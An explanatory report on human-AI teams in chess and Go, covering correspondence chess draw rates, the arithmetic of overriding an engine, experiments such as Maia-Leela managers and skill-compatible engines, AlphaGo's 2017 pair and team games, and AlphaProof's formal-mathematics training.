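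Edwards won the world championship with a score of only +2, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He had hoped to beat Sergey Osipov with a four-step plan. The pawns were locked, so he could move his pieces around for a long time without risk, and he wanted to get Osipov to advance one pawn to a square where it would be weak. It took him nearly 40 moves to get the pawn halfway there. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried another way and drew in 119 moves.

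He thinks long plans like this one, in positions with fixed pawns, are the main hope people have left. An engine searching 20 or 30 moves ahead may find no goal to play for in such a position. The Osipov game shows that a person can still come up with the plan, though here it didn't earn an extra half point.

Edwards attributes the change to engines that use neural networks, such as Leela and, since 2020, Stockfish. He writes that by 2023 strong correspondence events regularly ended without a win, and the federation's congress that year considered a new tiebreak rule to encourage more competitive play.

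### Why draws hide the answer

In the 32nd championship, 119 of the 136 games (87.5 percent) were draws, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022). This draw rate doesn't show that the people no longer matter.

Suppose two opponents are evenly matched, and D is the share of draws. The standard deviation of a single game's score is then

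σ = ½ × √(1 - D)

With D = 0.875, σ is about 0.18. The standard error over n games is σ/√n. To detect a scoring edge of one percentage point, or 51 percent instead of 50, we need an edge at least twice the standard error:

n = (2 × 0.177 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,250 games

An edge of one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points. Even with 1,250 games, a real edge of that size would pass the test only about half the time. The match would need around 2,500 games for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The whole championship had 136 games, all between teams.

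Draws reduce the noise in each score, but they shrink the stronger team's edge much faster. The table shows what winning 55 percent of decisive games is worth at the draw rates of the three kinds of tournament above and of the correspondence final.

| Share of draws | The team's edge in score, in percentage points | Games needed at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (ordinary games) | 3.1 | 660 |
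| 54% (team games) | 2.3 | 870 |
| 77% (engine games) | 1.2 | 1,740 |
| 87.5% (32nd correspondence championship) | 0.6 | 3,200 |

An advantage may also never turn into a win. If a person's idea improves a position by a fifth of a pawn but the opponent's engine can still hold the draw, the result doesn't change. An 87.5 percent draw rate is therefore consistent with people adding nothing or with people regularly finding slightly better moves.

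By the same arithmetic, the champion's score of +2 doesn't show that Edwards was the best player in the field, though he may well have been. The 136 games were a round robin, so 17 players played 16 games each. If all 17 had been equally good and every decisive game a coin toss, the chance of someone finishing with +2 or better would still have been about 90 percent.

### Three views of what is left for people

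On the most optimistic view, people still decide which lines are worth analysing and how much computing time each one gets. No engine can search every continuation deeply, so even someone who would lose every game to the engine could give valuable advice about where to look. Edwards's two opening novelties are real examples. In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that a team with the right operator could outperform the best computers.

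But novelties of this kind depend on engines misevaluating a position until someone makes them search further. Stronger engines misevaluate fewer positions, and both of Edwards's examples predate the change he describes. A program could also do some of this work by going through an opening systematically and spending more time on moves that look slightly inferior at first.

People can harm a human-engine team by entering the wrong move, trusting a plan too much, or overruling an engine that was right. The clerical error in the 32nd championship is an undeniable case. The 2017 freestyle result also fits the pessimistic view that people now only add errors, but such mistakes don't rule out that people also help. A team that loses one game in 200 to a typing error could still come out ahead if its better ideas won two.

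A third possibility is that the human role remains useful but programs take it over. When ZackS compared Shredder with Fritz, much of the people's work was choosing between the engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* describes a system by Tom Zahavy and colleagues that combines up to ten decision-making programs, starting with AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. If one approach gets stuck, the system can switch to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles of a kind that traditional chess programs may be unable to handle.

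This result supports Kasparov's idea that a good process matters, although the process here did not involve a human. A program that chooses among different players can evidently do better than a single strong player. The comparison was only with AlphaZero, though, and no one has tested whether a person choosing among the same ten programs would do better or worse than the program did.

I think the pessimistic view is the most likely for fast games with current engines, because the human player has hardly any time to find the rare position where the engine is wrong.

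 At days per move, the results fit a small human contribution about as well as none.

### The match that would settle it

A proper test would pit a human-engine team against the same engine playing alone, on equal terms. The person's thinking time would have to count, since the engine alone could use that time to search. Both sides would need equal access to opening databases and to computing time for preparation. It would also help to include a third side, in which a program took the person's place in choosing which lines to analyze and dividing up the computing time. If the human team beat the engine alone but not this third side, then guiding the engine would be valuable, but a program could do it instead of a person.

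It is hard to play enough games to measure what people add to an engine. Stockfish's developers needed 32,000 fast games to measure a gain of about 3 Elo points, and no human team could play that many. Starting from unbalanced openings, and playing each one twice with colours reversed, would produce more wins and so require fewer games. But teams could then no longer choose their openings, which may be the most useful thing people do. A match would probably have to include both games with assigned openings and games in which the teams choose their own.

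A more efficient test would look only at the moves on which the person overruled the engine. A much longer search could compare each of these moves with the engine's choice, and programs could then play many games from the position after each move. This would get far more information from each game, but it would miss a good human idea if the engine used for judging also undervalued it.

No match of the required size appears to have been played, and research on the question is scarce. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, classified 84 studies of chess decision-making from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated whether people and AI complement each other. They also warn that evidence of augmentation doesn't establish synergy. The closest tournament equivalent is still the 2006 final in which the team of Rajlich and Rybka finished one place above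 Rybka alone.

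## When a weaker partner can improve a stronger one

A player who would lose nearly every game to an engine can still improve the engine's play, but only if the player sometimes sees a better move than the engine does. Someone on the team must also recognise those cases often enough that the gains from overriding the engine, which means playing the weaker member's move instead, outweigh the harm from mistaken overrides.

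### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose a person and an engine each choose a move in 1,000 positions. The person's move is better in 50 of them and no better in the other 950. Assume that a bad override hurts as much, on average, as a good one helps. The outcome then depends on how well the person chooses when to override the engine.

| Share of the 50 good chances taken | Share of the other 950 positions overridden | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Balance |
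|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50 | 950 | -900 |
| 95% | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 5% | 30 | 47.5 | -17.5 |
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 10 | 4.75 | +5.25 |

Positions where the engine's move should stand are 19 times as common as positions where it should be overridden, so a partner who judges 95 percent of each kind correctly makes as many wrong overrides as right ones and adds nothing. A partner who overrides only about 15 times misses most of the chances to improve on the engine's move but still helps.

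If a good override raises the chance of winning by g and a bad one lowers it by l, overriding helps on average when the share of good ones exceeds l/(g + l). When g and l are equal, that share is half. In Go, saving a large ring of stones that the engine is about to lose might raise the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, while a needless override elsewhere might lower it by 2. A person could then be wrong 25 times out of 26 without reducing the average chance of winning. In a sharp chess position, the possible loss can be much larger than the gain. If a good override adds 1 point and a blunder subtracts 50, about 98 percent of overrides have to be right.

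Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) study yes-or-no decisions, such as medical diagnoses, in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* In corrective overriding, a right human answer replaces a wrong machine answer. In detrimental overriding, a wrong human answer replaces a right machine answer. If the team keeps every answer on which both members agree, it beats the machine exactly when corrective overriding is more common than detrimental overriding. To beat the human as well, the team must replace more wrong human answers than right ones with the machine's answers.

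### Why confidence is a poor guide

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that a team that follows whichever member is more confident will, in some situations, do worse than its less accurate member. This is true even if both members are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. The result applies to every fixed rule that turns the members' stated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member. Such a rule can safely make an exception only when the other member is completely certain, and 95 percent isn't enough.

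Suppose a chess player is 90 percent sure of her move in each of 100 positions and is right in 90 of them, so her confidence is accurate. An engine picks the same move in 88 of those positions, and all 88 moves are right. In the other 12, she is right only twice. If she overrides the engine whenever she is 90 percent sure, she makes two good overrides and ten bad ones.

The human player needs to know how often she is right when the engine disagrees with her, not how often she is right overall. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team has to learn this from records of both members' choices and the results. The amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle tournament may have picked up some knowledge of this kind from their many engine games.

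### Maia and Leela as one team

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) tested such teams in chess. Maia, a network that imitates human play, took the place of the person, and a self-taught Leela network was the engine. Maia had a rating of 1900, and both networks played without search.

Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish. If they chose the same move, the team played it, and if not, a manager picked one of their two moves. In each condition, the team played 1,000 games, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The last column below is calculated from the scores using the Elo formula.

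| Who chose the moves | Average score against Stockfish | Elo difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | -36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Team, expert manager at search depth 1 | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Team, expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 | +71 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Team, approximate oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

A manager that picked at random scored between Maia and Leela, so mixing their moves wasn't enough by itself to improve on Leela. The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which evaluated the two proposed moves and chose the better one.

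The trained manager was a network whose input was the board but not the proposed moves. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where the members disagreed and played out both moves, using the current manager to choose between the members for the rest of each game. The network learned from the results which member to choose in which positions.

All of these managers produced synergy, since the team beat its better member. The trained manager's advantage over the expert is less certain. With 1,000 games per condition, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most 2.2 percentage points. The trained manager led the depth-1 expert by 6.6 points, or about three standard errors, and the best expert by 4.25 points, or about two.

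### Why a stronger expert hardly helped

At a search depth of 15, the expert would have scored 0.942 playing on its own. As a manager, it never got the team above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it suffered from the "curse of knowledge". It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela supplied the moves that followed.

For example, Maia might propose a sacrifice that wins 90 percent of the time with perfect follow-up, while Leela proposes a quiet move that wins 70 percent. The expert picks the sacrifice. If the team finds the right follow-up only half the time and otherwise wins 20 percent of its games, the sacrifice wins 55 percent overall. The quiet move might still win 65 percent, because it is easier to play. Beginners have the same difficulty when they follow an engine's advice into positions they can't handle.

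The manager had learned from games that this team finished, so its choices took the members' later mistakes into account. It had also learned some chess, as its network gave more weight to pieces under attack than to others, although nobody had shown it how pieces move. There was no sign that it predicted which moves Maia and Leela would propose.

The manager's choices don't follow a simple rule. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions in which it preferred Maia with those in which it preferred Leela, using 15 features such as material, pawn structure and the number of possible attacks. Each feature differed only slightly between the two groups. When they trained a manager to use a weighted sum of the features, it learned to always choose the same team member. A deep network that could combine the features in more complex ways scored 0.47, which was still better than Maia alone. A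 human manager would therefore probably gain little from a rule of thumb such as trusting the human-like player in endgames.

### What happened as the gap grew

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about half. When the gap between Maia and Leela was smallest, the expert and the trained manager both still improved on Leela, though the expert improved on it by more. With the two larger gaps, neither did. The oracle's team still scored considerably more than Leela alone.

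The oracle seldom chose the weaker member's move, so a few important decisions apparently accounted for most of its gain. Such decisions are hard to find. In the earlier example, a person who takes 60 percent of the good chances can override wrongly in up to 3.2 percent of the other positions before the losses outweigh the gains. If the weaker member's move is better in only 0.5 percent of positions, that limit falls to 0.3 percent. There are also fewer examples of these positions for training a manager.

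Ciancarini and Pareschi describe human intervention as an "asymmetric error channel" once the machine is much stronger, because people then have many more chances to spoil its moves than to improve them. People may still help in other ways, such as choosing the tools or setting the objectives.

Campagner and colleagues describe another obstacle, which they call the dominance trap. In their seven clinical case studies, a large advantage for the algorithm could make people less likely to correct it, even when they were capable of doing so. Networks like Maia can't be discouraged this way, so the chess experiment leaves out a problem that real teams may have.

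### How much the oracle shows

When Maia and Leela disagreed, the oracle played out both moves to the end of the game, with the stronger member choosing the team's later moves and the actual opponent program, Stockfish, replying. It then chose the move that had led to the better result. No team can do this in a real game, since it would need an exact copy of its opponent. The oracle could even pick a bad move because Stockfish had answered it badly in the playout.

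Knowing the results in advance can raise a score even if the two members have no complementary strengths. Suppose two players each win 40 percent of their games, and their results are independent. Someone who saw both results beforehand and picked the better one would win 1 - 0.6² = 64 percent. The oracle had a similar advantage whenever the two members disagreed. Running it with two similar Leela networks would show how much of the 0.799 came from this advantage, but the study didn't include that test.

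The oracle's score therefore measures a team's potential against one known opponent, and real teams may be able to reach only a small part of it. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a person could improve a full-strength engine. Without search, Leela makes many tactical mistakes that a partner can avoid, but search would remove most of them. Maia is also an imperfect substitute for people, since it matches only a little over half of their moves.

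### Teams made only of machines

Maia and Leela were trained differently, so the benefit might come from variety in general and have little to do with human play. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of the ten-player system that beat AlphaZero. None of its players was human-like. All ten share a single network, with an extra input that selects the player. Nine earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from the others, while player 0 tried only to win. Together, the ten played as many training games as the single AlphaZero they later faced.

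The matches began from 74 openings that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen to favour one side, which reduced the number of draws.

| Who played against AlphaZero | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | 30 |
| A player chosen for each opening from its other results there | 57.18% | 50 |
| The best player for each opening, chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

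More than half of the 50-point lead came from player 0 being stronger than AlphaZero, perhaps because it had trained against more varied opponents. Choosing a player for each opening added about 20 points. This required hundreds of earlier games from the same opening against the same opponent, so it resembles preparation more than judgement during play. Zahavy and colleagues got worse results when they tried switching between players within a single search.

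They also tested whether variety was better than repeated attempts. On chess puzzles that are hard for engines, the team solved more than player 0 did with the same number of separate searches. As with Maia and Leela, producing good alternatives was easier than recognising them, and the selection rule often failed to choose the player who had the right solution.

A person can also manage a team of programs. *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* describes the 3-Hirn ("triple brain") method, in which two different programs propose moves and a human makes the final choice. Althöfer (1998) reports that he used a later version, in which each program proposes a list of moves, to beat the grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, where the pieces start in a random order. Because his opponent was human, the result doesn't show whether Althöfer's choices made the team better than either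 program alone.

These experiments suggest that a useful partner has to make different mistakes than its stronger teammate does, whether or not it plays like a human. To find out if human-like play has any special value, researchers could replace Maia with an equally strong network that learned from self-play and see whether the team gains as much.

### Experiments with people and AI outside games

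Many studies outside games have tested real people and measured the human's, the AI's and the team's scores, all of which are needed to test for synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

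On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two members (g = -0.23). When the human was the better member, the team beat both members (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54).

Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. Both had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

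| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Bad overrides of the AI outnumbered good ones by 4 per 100 cases in the hotel review task, while good overrides outnumbered bad ones by 17 per 100 in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, so when the AI was stronger, the weaker partner usually made that decision. The weaker partner also has the final decision when a chess player can overrule a modern engine.

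This pattern is consistent with the Maia–Leela results, but it doesn't rule out synergy with a stronger AI. The experiments varied widely, and most asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. Teams did relatively better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, though the average gain on these tasks (g = 0.19) was not clearly different from zero.

The average loss may also depend on the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis showed no overall effect for the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, the same team found a loss again in a later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract their results. Almost none of these studies had been in the earlier analysis.

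| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better member | -0.23 | -0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the newer loss to -0.20, which is still statistically significant. The same researchers used much the same statistical method, so the newer result isn't an independent replication. The AI agents may also have missed studies or misread results, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

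In the newer analysis, synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the comparison was exploratory and these experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. A comparable division in chess would have a person choose the openings and the engine make every later move.

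## Team play in Go, and partners who take turns

In freestyle chess, a team can always play the engine's move, so it never has to be weaker than the engine. Partners who take turns can't always play the stronger partner's move, because the weaker one has to choose some of the moves alone. How the members share decisions therefore affects what we can conclude from a team's results.

| Arrangement | How the team chooses a move | Example | What its games can test |
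|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | One member suggests moves and another decides | Freestyle chess | Whether a person improves an engine, if the engine also plays alone |
| Consulting | The members discuss the position and agree on a move | Team Go, 2017 | Whether a group plays better than its members |
| Alternating | The members take turns, without discussion | Pair Go, 2017 | Whether partners can build on each other's moves |

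### AlphaGo against Ke Jie

Both Go examples come from the Future of Go Summit, held in Wuzhen, China, from 23 to 27 May 2017. The main event was a three-game match on even terms between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. DeepMind entered AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaGo won all three games. Ke lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two after 155 and 209 moves. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win by any margin, so the half point doesn't mean Ke came close. About an hour into the second game, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis tweeted that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation, but Ke later lost ground in the lower part of the board. Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reported that this defeat decided the match. The two team games followed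 the next day.

### Pair Go

On 26 May, Gu Li, an eight-time world champion, played Lian Xiao, who held two major Chinese titles. Each had AlphaGo as a partner. Gu moved first, for Black, then Lian for White, then Gu's AlphaGo, then Lian's, and the four continued in that order. The time limit was one hour, followed by one minute per move.

The partners could not discuss their plans, according to CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017). After about 30 stones, AlphaGo's unconventional moves made both professionals think for a long time. Lian used up his hour and had to play every later move within a minute. He then found a weakness on the left side and threatened to capture a large group of black stones.

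After Lian played move 198, Gu's AlphaGo proposed to resign. Gu refused, and his side played on until it resigned after move 220.

AlphaGo may have underestimated Gu's chances because its estimates were based on play at its own level. In this game, two people chose half the moves, one of them with only a minute for each, and a lead is less secure when both sides can make large mistakes. Shin Jin-seo noticed something similar in KataGo nine years later. He said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind.

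### What the pair game could show

AlphaGo played on both sides, so the game mainly compared Gu and Lian as partners, and one game is weak evidence of which was better. The game couldn't show whether either of them improved AlphaGo, because AlphaGo never played alone against a pair, and the rules forced each pair to use a professional's move every second turn.

Suppose AlphaGo's average move loses 0.1 points of territory and a professional's loses 0.5. Each side made 110 moves in this game, so AlphaGo alone would lose 11 points, the professional alone would lose 55, and the two taking turns would lose 33 if neither affected how well the other played. A pair that lost only 25 points would be working together very well, but it would still lose 14 more points than AlphaGo alone.

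Accounts of how well the partners worked together differ. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from a DeepMind report, describes partners who agreed with each other's moves but were occasionally surprised, while CGTN describes prolonged confusion. Both accounts may be true, since a player can be puzzled by a partner's move and still find a good continuation.

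David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, called the day a glimpse of a future in which people work with AI "to create something more than was ever possible before", Google (2017) reported. The game provides no evidence of such synergy. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, made the more modest claim that the game showed the potential for people to gain new insights with AI. Gu said he expected to learn a lot from AlphaGo's surprising moves. DeepMind's *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* had also presented pair Go as a way of learning together, so DeepMind probably never meant the game as a test of strength.

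### Team Go

That afternoon, the world champions Chen Yaoye, Zhou Ruiyang, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing played as a team against AlphaGo. They could talk throughout the game and try out variations on a separate board. Each side had two and a half hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. The five resigned after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* concluded that combining the five players had not created any chances against AlphaGo.

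Consulting lets players catch each other's oversights and divide up the analysis. But a group can reject a good idea that only one member sees. While watching this game, Ke suggested a move that AlphaGo might play, and the other professionals in the room teased him until AlphaGo played it. Discussion is also unlikely to correct a mistake that all five players share.

The professionals lost this game despite pooling their judgement, but we can't tell from one loss how much that helped. Suppose a top professional would beat this version of AlphaGo in 4 percent of games. That player would still lose 60 in a row about 9 percent of the time, so the 60–0 record doesn't rule out a 4 percent chance. If consulting made the professionals 400 Elo points stronger, which would be an enormous gain, the team's chance of winning would rise only to about 29 percent.

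### After Wuzhen

The summit was AlphaGo's last competitive event, and reliable results are hard to find for later games that paired professionals with programs. Pair Go remains popular among human players. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, reported on a tournament at Nagoya Castle in September 2026 in which professionals from Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan played in all-human pairs.

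### Why a strong engine can be a poor partner

An engine in a pair game plans as if it would play every remaining move for its side, which was also the problem with the expert manager that chose between Maia's and Leela's moves. The engine may start a plan that its partner can't finish, or reject a move that would confuse the weaker opponent. DeepMind's announcement and closing report on the summit don't mention any special training of AlphaGo for its human partners.

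In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in chess. They used programs for all the players so that they could run thousands of games. The weak partner was a version of Maia, the network that imitates human play, trained on games by Lichess players rated about 1100, who are weaker than roughly 80 percent of players on the site. The strong partner was a small version of Leela, which the team estimated at about 3,050 Elo.

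They used two forms of partner chess:

- In tag-team chess, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. The partners can't consult.
- In hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type. People play this version too. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that with a weaker partner he often picks a worse move that suits them better.

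### Three engines built for a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues built three adapted engines. Tree runs a search guided by Maia's network, so it concentrates on moves its partner might play. Attuned is Leela's network after further training on games between teams that each paired Leela with Maia. The researchers generated 10,000 such games for each form of chess and used 80 percent of them for training.

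Expector needs models of the other players but no training of its own. In tag-team chess, it searches two half-moves past each candidate move and averages over the four possible results of the next two coin tosses. The chances of winning in this example are invented.

| Who replies for the opponents, and who then moves for the team | Sharp move | Solid move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, then the strong partner | 70% | 64% |
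| Leela, then Maia | 40% | 60% |
| Maia, then the strong partner | 80% | 68% |
| Maia, then Maia | 50% | 64% |
| Average | 60% | 64% |

An ordinary engine plans as if only the first row could happen, so it plays the sharp move, while Expector plays the solid one. In hand-and-brain chess, Expector makes a similar calculation for each type of piece, averaging over the moves Maia might make with that type.

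### The best player was not the best partner

Each adapted engine teamed up with Maia and played against Leela with an identical Maia. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela and Maia | Hand and brain, against Leela and Maia | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
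| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The last column gives the tag-team versions of Expector and Attuned. By the Elo formula, Expector playing alone was about 315 points weaker than Leela, but its team was about 119 points stronger than Leela's. Being weak was not enough to make an engine a good partner, since a second Maia did very badly in that role.

A version of Attuned trained only on Leela's moves from the tag-team games, and not on Maia's, shows the trade-off between playing well in ordinary chess and being a good tag-team partner. It scored 36.5 percent against Leela in ordinary chess, far better than the standard version, but only 52 percent as a tag-team partner.

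Leela was surprisingly little help as the brain. Maia playing alone still scored 40 percent against the team of Leela and Maia, so a superhuman engine's guidance was worth only about 70 Elo points to a weak player. Naming a piece can steer Maia away from a mistake, but if Leela names the knight for one particular move, Maia may play a different and worse knight move.

### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

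An engine could raise these scores either by helping its Maia partner or by setting traps for the Maia on the opposing team. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one Expector that only tried to trick the opposing Maia and another that only tried to help its own. In tag-team chess, the first scored 62.5 percent and the second 57 percent.

Helping alone was therefore worth about 50 Elo points. But much of Expector's success depended on a weak player to exploit. Against Leela playing alone, the traps would lose most of their value, and Maia would still make half the team's moves. Like pair Go, these experiments compare partners, and they don't show that the weaker partner improves the stronger one.

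In hand-and-brain chess, Tree seems to have relied even less on helping its partner. Its choice of pieces made its own Maia's moves slightly worse on average. But when it steered Maia to a different move, the opponents lost more on their next turn than they did after similar corrections by Leela.

### Adapting to the wrong partner

An engine adapted to one partner can play badly with another. Hamade and colleagues paired the engines designed for the 1100-rated Maia with a version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1900. In tag-team chess, Tree's score fell from 56.5 to 41.5 percent, below Leela's in the same role. But engines designed for the stronger Maia always beat Leela when they played with the weaker one. The researchers suspect that engines designed for the weaker Maia take more risks to set traps, which backfire when the opponent doesn't fall for them.

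The partner's style of play mattered as well as its strength. The researchers also weakened Stockfish until it played at the level of the 1100-rated Maia. When both teams had this weakened Stockfish as a partner, the Expector and Attuned designed for Maia each scored only 44 percent against Leela's team. An engine that adapts to human partners therefore needs some model of how people play.

No people took part in these experiments. The closest substitute was a set of 23 Maia models, each imitating one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. Expector didn't have those individual models, so it planned with the general Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3 percent, a lead of about 23 Elo points, and it clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23 partners. Its lead was 119 points when it had an exact model of its partner, so an engine paired with a real person would probably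 gain much less than the main results suggest.

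## Which other fields meet the conditions that games meet

Chess and Go programs could stop learning from human games because the games themselves provide four things:

- Exact rules. A program can work out the position after any move.
- Cheap simulation. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours.
- An automatic and correct verdict. The rules determine who won.
- A fixed goal. Both players want to win, and nothing else counts.

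Where a field lacks one of these conditions, people usually have to supply examples, judge results or decide what to aim for. The table is a rough assessment.

| Field | Exact rules | Cheap simulation | Correct automatic verdict | Fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the formal statement | Once someone has chosen the statement |
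| Mathematics questions with known answers | Not for the reasoning | Yes | For the answer only | Yes |
| Programming | Yes | Usually | Only as good as the tests | Only if the tests capture what the user wants |
| AI research | No | No | No | No |

### AlphaProof

Mathematics comes closest to a board game when people write it in a formal language such as Lean. A Lean user builds a proof from tactics, small programs that each advance the argument by a step, like moves in a game. Lean's core program then checks the whole proof, which corresponds to applying the game's rules.

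*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs, and a search tries out the tactics. Each tactic subtracts one point, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need five and three more steps, the position before the split is worth -6, because the split subtracts one point and the longer part subtracts five.

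The main training loop works like this:

1. A language model translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean.
2. A scheduler picks a statement, preferring new ones and those that the program solves only some of the time. It asks the program, at random, to prove or disprove the statement.
3. The program searches until it succeeds or uses up its computing allowance, which grows after failures.
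4. Lean checks the result. Training makes the tactics in successful proofs more probable and ignores failed attempts.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and playing from there produces all the positions a program needs to practise. Mathematics has no such starting point, so somebody has to supply the problems. DeepMind began with about a million problems in ordinary language and turned them into about 80 million formal statements. Wrong translations were still useful because the program could try to prove or disprove them. The translation took about 100,000 days of computing on a single TPU, more than the 80,000 used by the main training loop. A supply of suitable problems is therefore a fifth condition, easy to overlook because games meet it automatically.

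AlphaProof also learned from human proofs. Before the loop began, its network trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics. Those steps still made up 10 percent of the training examples during the loop. The published learning curves start after the network had trained on these proof steps, so they don't show whether formal mathematics has passed the data threshold.

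For each of the hardest problems, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof runs its training loop again on those. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2 percent with two minutes of search on one chip, 43.7 percent with 12 hours, and 58.3 percent with 500 chip-days of extra training per problem.

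At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took the program two to three days. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof solved 20 percent of the past combinatorics problems, even with extra training, compared with more than 70 percent in algebra and number theory. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics. In a test, it correctly translated 33 percent of combinatorics problems, compared with 81 percent in algebra and 77 percent in number theory. AlphaProof may have had fewer good practice problems in combinatorics, though the subject could also be harder.

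### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The translator's overall success rate was 60 percent on 50 representative Olympiad problems. A proof of a mistranslated statement could pass every check and still prove a different theorem from the one intended.

Anyone judging a machine's new mathematical result needs to know whether a proof checker accepted the argument and whether a person compared the formal statement with the claim. A proof in ordinary language remains unverified until experts have read it or someone has formalised it. These checks matter more as newer systems go beyond AlphaProof's 2024 results and produce proofs faster than people can read them.

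Choosing what to prove is another problem. AlphaProof worked on competition problems with a fixed library of concepts, while mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions are interesting. Hubert and colleagues leave open how a program could learn to judge what is interesting.

### Language models and checkable answers

Language models can also learn by trial and error without a formal language. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a simple program compares each final answer with the known one or runs tests on the code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, wrote that the company's latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

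A common version of the method gives each solution a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one -0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs to learn from such problems.

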